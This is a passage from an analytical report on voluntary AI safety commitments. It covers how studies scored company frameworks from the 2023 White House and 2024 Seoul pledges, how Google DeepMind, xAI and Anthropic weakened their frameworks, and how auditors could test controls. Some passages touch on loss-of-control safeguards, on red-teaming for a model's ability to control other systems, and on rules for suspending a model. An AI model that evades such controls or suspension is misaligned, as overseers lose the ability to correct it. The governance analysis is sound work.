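Specific wording didn't guarantee compliance. The promise to reward people who report flaws is among the easiest to understand, and companies have a reason to publicise such rewards because they want people to come forward, yet half the companies scored zero on it. Every company described what its models could do, which also advertises the models. A company's own interest seems to predict the results at least as well as the precision of the promise does.

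Two researchers scored every company on every indicator separately, and disagreed in 117 of 480 cases before the team settled on a final score. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, but another team could reasonably have withheld it because encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A promise this vague is hard to break, because almost any constructive step satisfies it.

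None of the 30 indicators covers whether a model has learned the goals its makers intended, so even a full score would have been weak evidence about technical alignment. The closest indicators are those on safety research and red-teaming (adversarial testing). Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the risks listed in the red-teaming commitment, which included a model's ability to control other systems.

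### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were narrower and more demanding. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, lists the main promises. Each company would publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it considered a model's risks intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The thresholds were due before the summit in France in early 2025.

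This pledge does well on three of the four questions for judging a clause. It concerns the model's risks, each company must act, and anyone can check whether each company published its framework on time. But companies choose their own thresholds, as they do under the EU's code of practice.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists four more that joined later in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) last recorded new signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, reported later that month that most of the original 16, including Mistral, had failed to keep some part of the commitments.

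By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can't have prompted theirs. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others released frameworks in the ten days or so before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline made a difference.

The ministers in Seoul had a similar deadline for their own proposals on thresholds, but the Paris statement contained none. A company could keep its promise alone by publishing a document, while the ministers needed 27 governments and the EU to agree on one, which may explain part of the contrast.

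### What the frameworks contained

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54 percent.

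These percentages aren't comparable with those for the White House commitments. OpenAI scored 83 percent in one study and 33 percent in the other mainly because Wang and colleagues awarded a point for minimal public evidence, while Stelling and colleagues used a standard they call aspirational. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

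Within the study, measures against loss of control had a median score of 6 percent, the lowest of any group of safeguards. The highest score on these measures was OpenAI's 30 percent, while the highest score for preventing the theft of models was 74 percent. Engineers have decades of experience protecting computers, but nobody knows how to show reliably that a capable model is aligned.

Companies mostly responded to that gap by describing research. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" for safety but gave no plan for producing one. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no acceptable level of risk for them. Cohere left out risks from autonomous systems, saying that research on them was immature. Even with the subject narrowed to severe risks from advanced models, the companies had no method they could promise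 to use.

Other omissions have less to do with unsolved research problems. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Banks and nuclear operators already have internal auditors, so an AI company could do the same without waiting for advances in alignment research.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the written commitments, so a company that made excellent promises and ignored them would score higher than one with strong practices and a brief document. xAI's framework, for example, promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and test results.

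### Narrow documents that lost content

Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025, and the changes that Stelling and colleagues list include all four kinds of dilution.

| Kind of loss | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer object | Help with "dual-use scientific protocols" | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| No named actor | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |
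| No test | AI research speeding up, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | AI research "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Added excuse | The company will update the case for a model's safety | It may do so if it considers this necessary |

Google DeepMind rewrote its own document without a request from any coalition of governments, and the document covers a far narrower subject than any OECD or UNESCO text. xAI also weakened its framework in 2025, even though it covers fewer kinds of risk than Google DeepMind's, the broadest of the companies' frameworks. This is evidence against blaming breadth for the changes, as a supporter of the dilution claim might.

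In its February draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the final version, published in August, it dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement. The draft also included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version omitted them. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because its model had exceeded them, but a limit that the company can remove so easily gives outsiders little protection.

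Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it removed its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. It explained its reasons at length. According to a passage quoted in *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, the company wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". It still promised to delay development where necessary, but only while it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors.

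However, the company's explanation did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. *Silent Revision* classifies this change as only partly announced, because the company had described the removal of firm unilateral commitments in general terms.

There is a reasonable case for such revisions. If one company pauses while its rivals continue, a less careful developer may produce an equally dangerous model. A promise that nobody expects a company to keep is also of little use. But the promise to pause was most valuable when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. Several frameworks measure a company's duties against its competitors' behaviour, which allows each company to lower its standards because another has.

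Some of these documents now have legal consequences. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. The EU's code of practice also requires its signatories to have a framework. Legislators had something to enforce because the voluntary texts were precise, whereas a principle about human values would have been hard to enforce. But the risk of fines also gives companies a new reason to weaken their commitments, for example by writing "may" instead of "will".

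### Whether specific pledges did better

The Seoul pledge probably changed what companies published, and this is easier to show than any effect of the OECD principles on what anybody did. This is some evidence that it helps to name who must act and set a deadline, but it is much weaker evidence that specific pledges make AI systems safer.

Companies chose which pledges to sign. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the Seoul signatories as self-selected and notes that companies revise such commitments unilaterally. In Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments, the seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments.

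The studies measured compliance after the companies had signed, and nobody had scored the same companies on the same questions beforehand. The compliance rates therefore don't show how many companies each promise changed. For example, if ten companies promise to publish safety tests and nine already do, compliance reaches 100 percent when the tenth starts, but the promise has changed only one company. If the ten also promise outside audits, which none of them has, and four start them, compliance is only 40 percent even though that promise has changed four companies.

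The scores also capture what companies published more easily than what they did. Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to disclose their actions. A company might protect its model weights well, keep the details secret because publishing them could help thieves, and still receive the same zero as a company with no protection. Scores can also be too high, because companies that made no images or sound automatically passed the indicators on marking such content, which raised the average for that commitment from 84 to 92 percent.

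An auditor with access could avoid some of these errors. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how an auditor could turn each commitment into controls, or specific procedures to check. For example, a promise to respond quickly to dangerous behaviour might become a rule that an engineer must be able to suspend a model within an hour at any time of day. The auditor could then test the rule at three in the morning, though someone would still have to decide whether an hour is fast enough.

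Comparing broad lists with narrow pledges also means comparing different signatories. Governments adopted the OECD principles and could count many existing policies as implementation, while the companies that made pledges in Seoul each had to produce one new document. Nobody has scored the same organisations on both a broad list and a narrow pledge over the same period.

Two agreements from late 2026 may make that possible. On 29 September President Trump announced that technology executives had agreed to set voluntary standards for AI (The Korea Herald, *Trump, AI CEOs sign safety pact*, 2026). *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대* (유, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The commitment extends safety checks to external audits and supervision by company boards, two areas where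 most earlier frameworks were weak.

About two months later, leading developers agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, a list of ten that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that hosts conferences on British-American relations, drafted the principles to promote a "human-centred approach" to AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia signed both documents, so researchers could compare what these companies do under each. They would need to record the companies' practices soon, before either agreement has had much time to change them.
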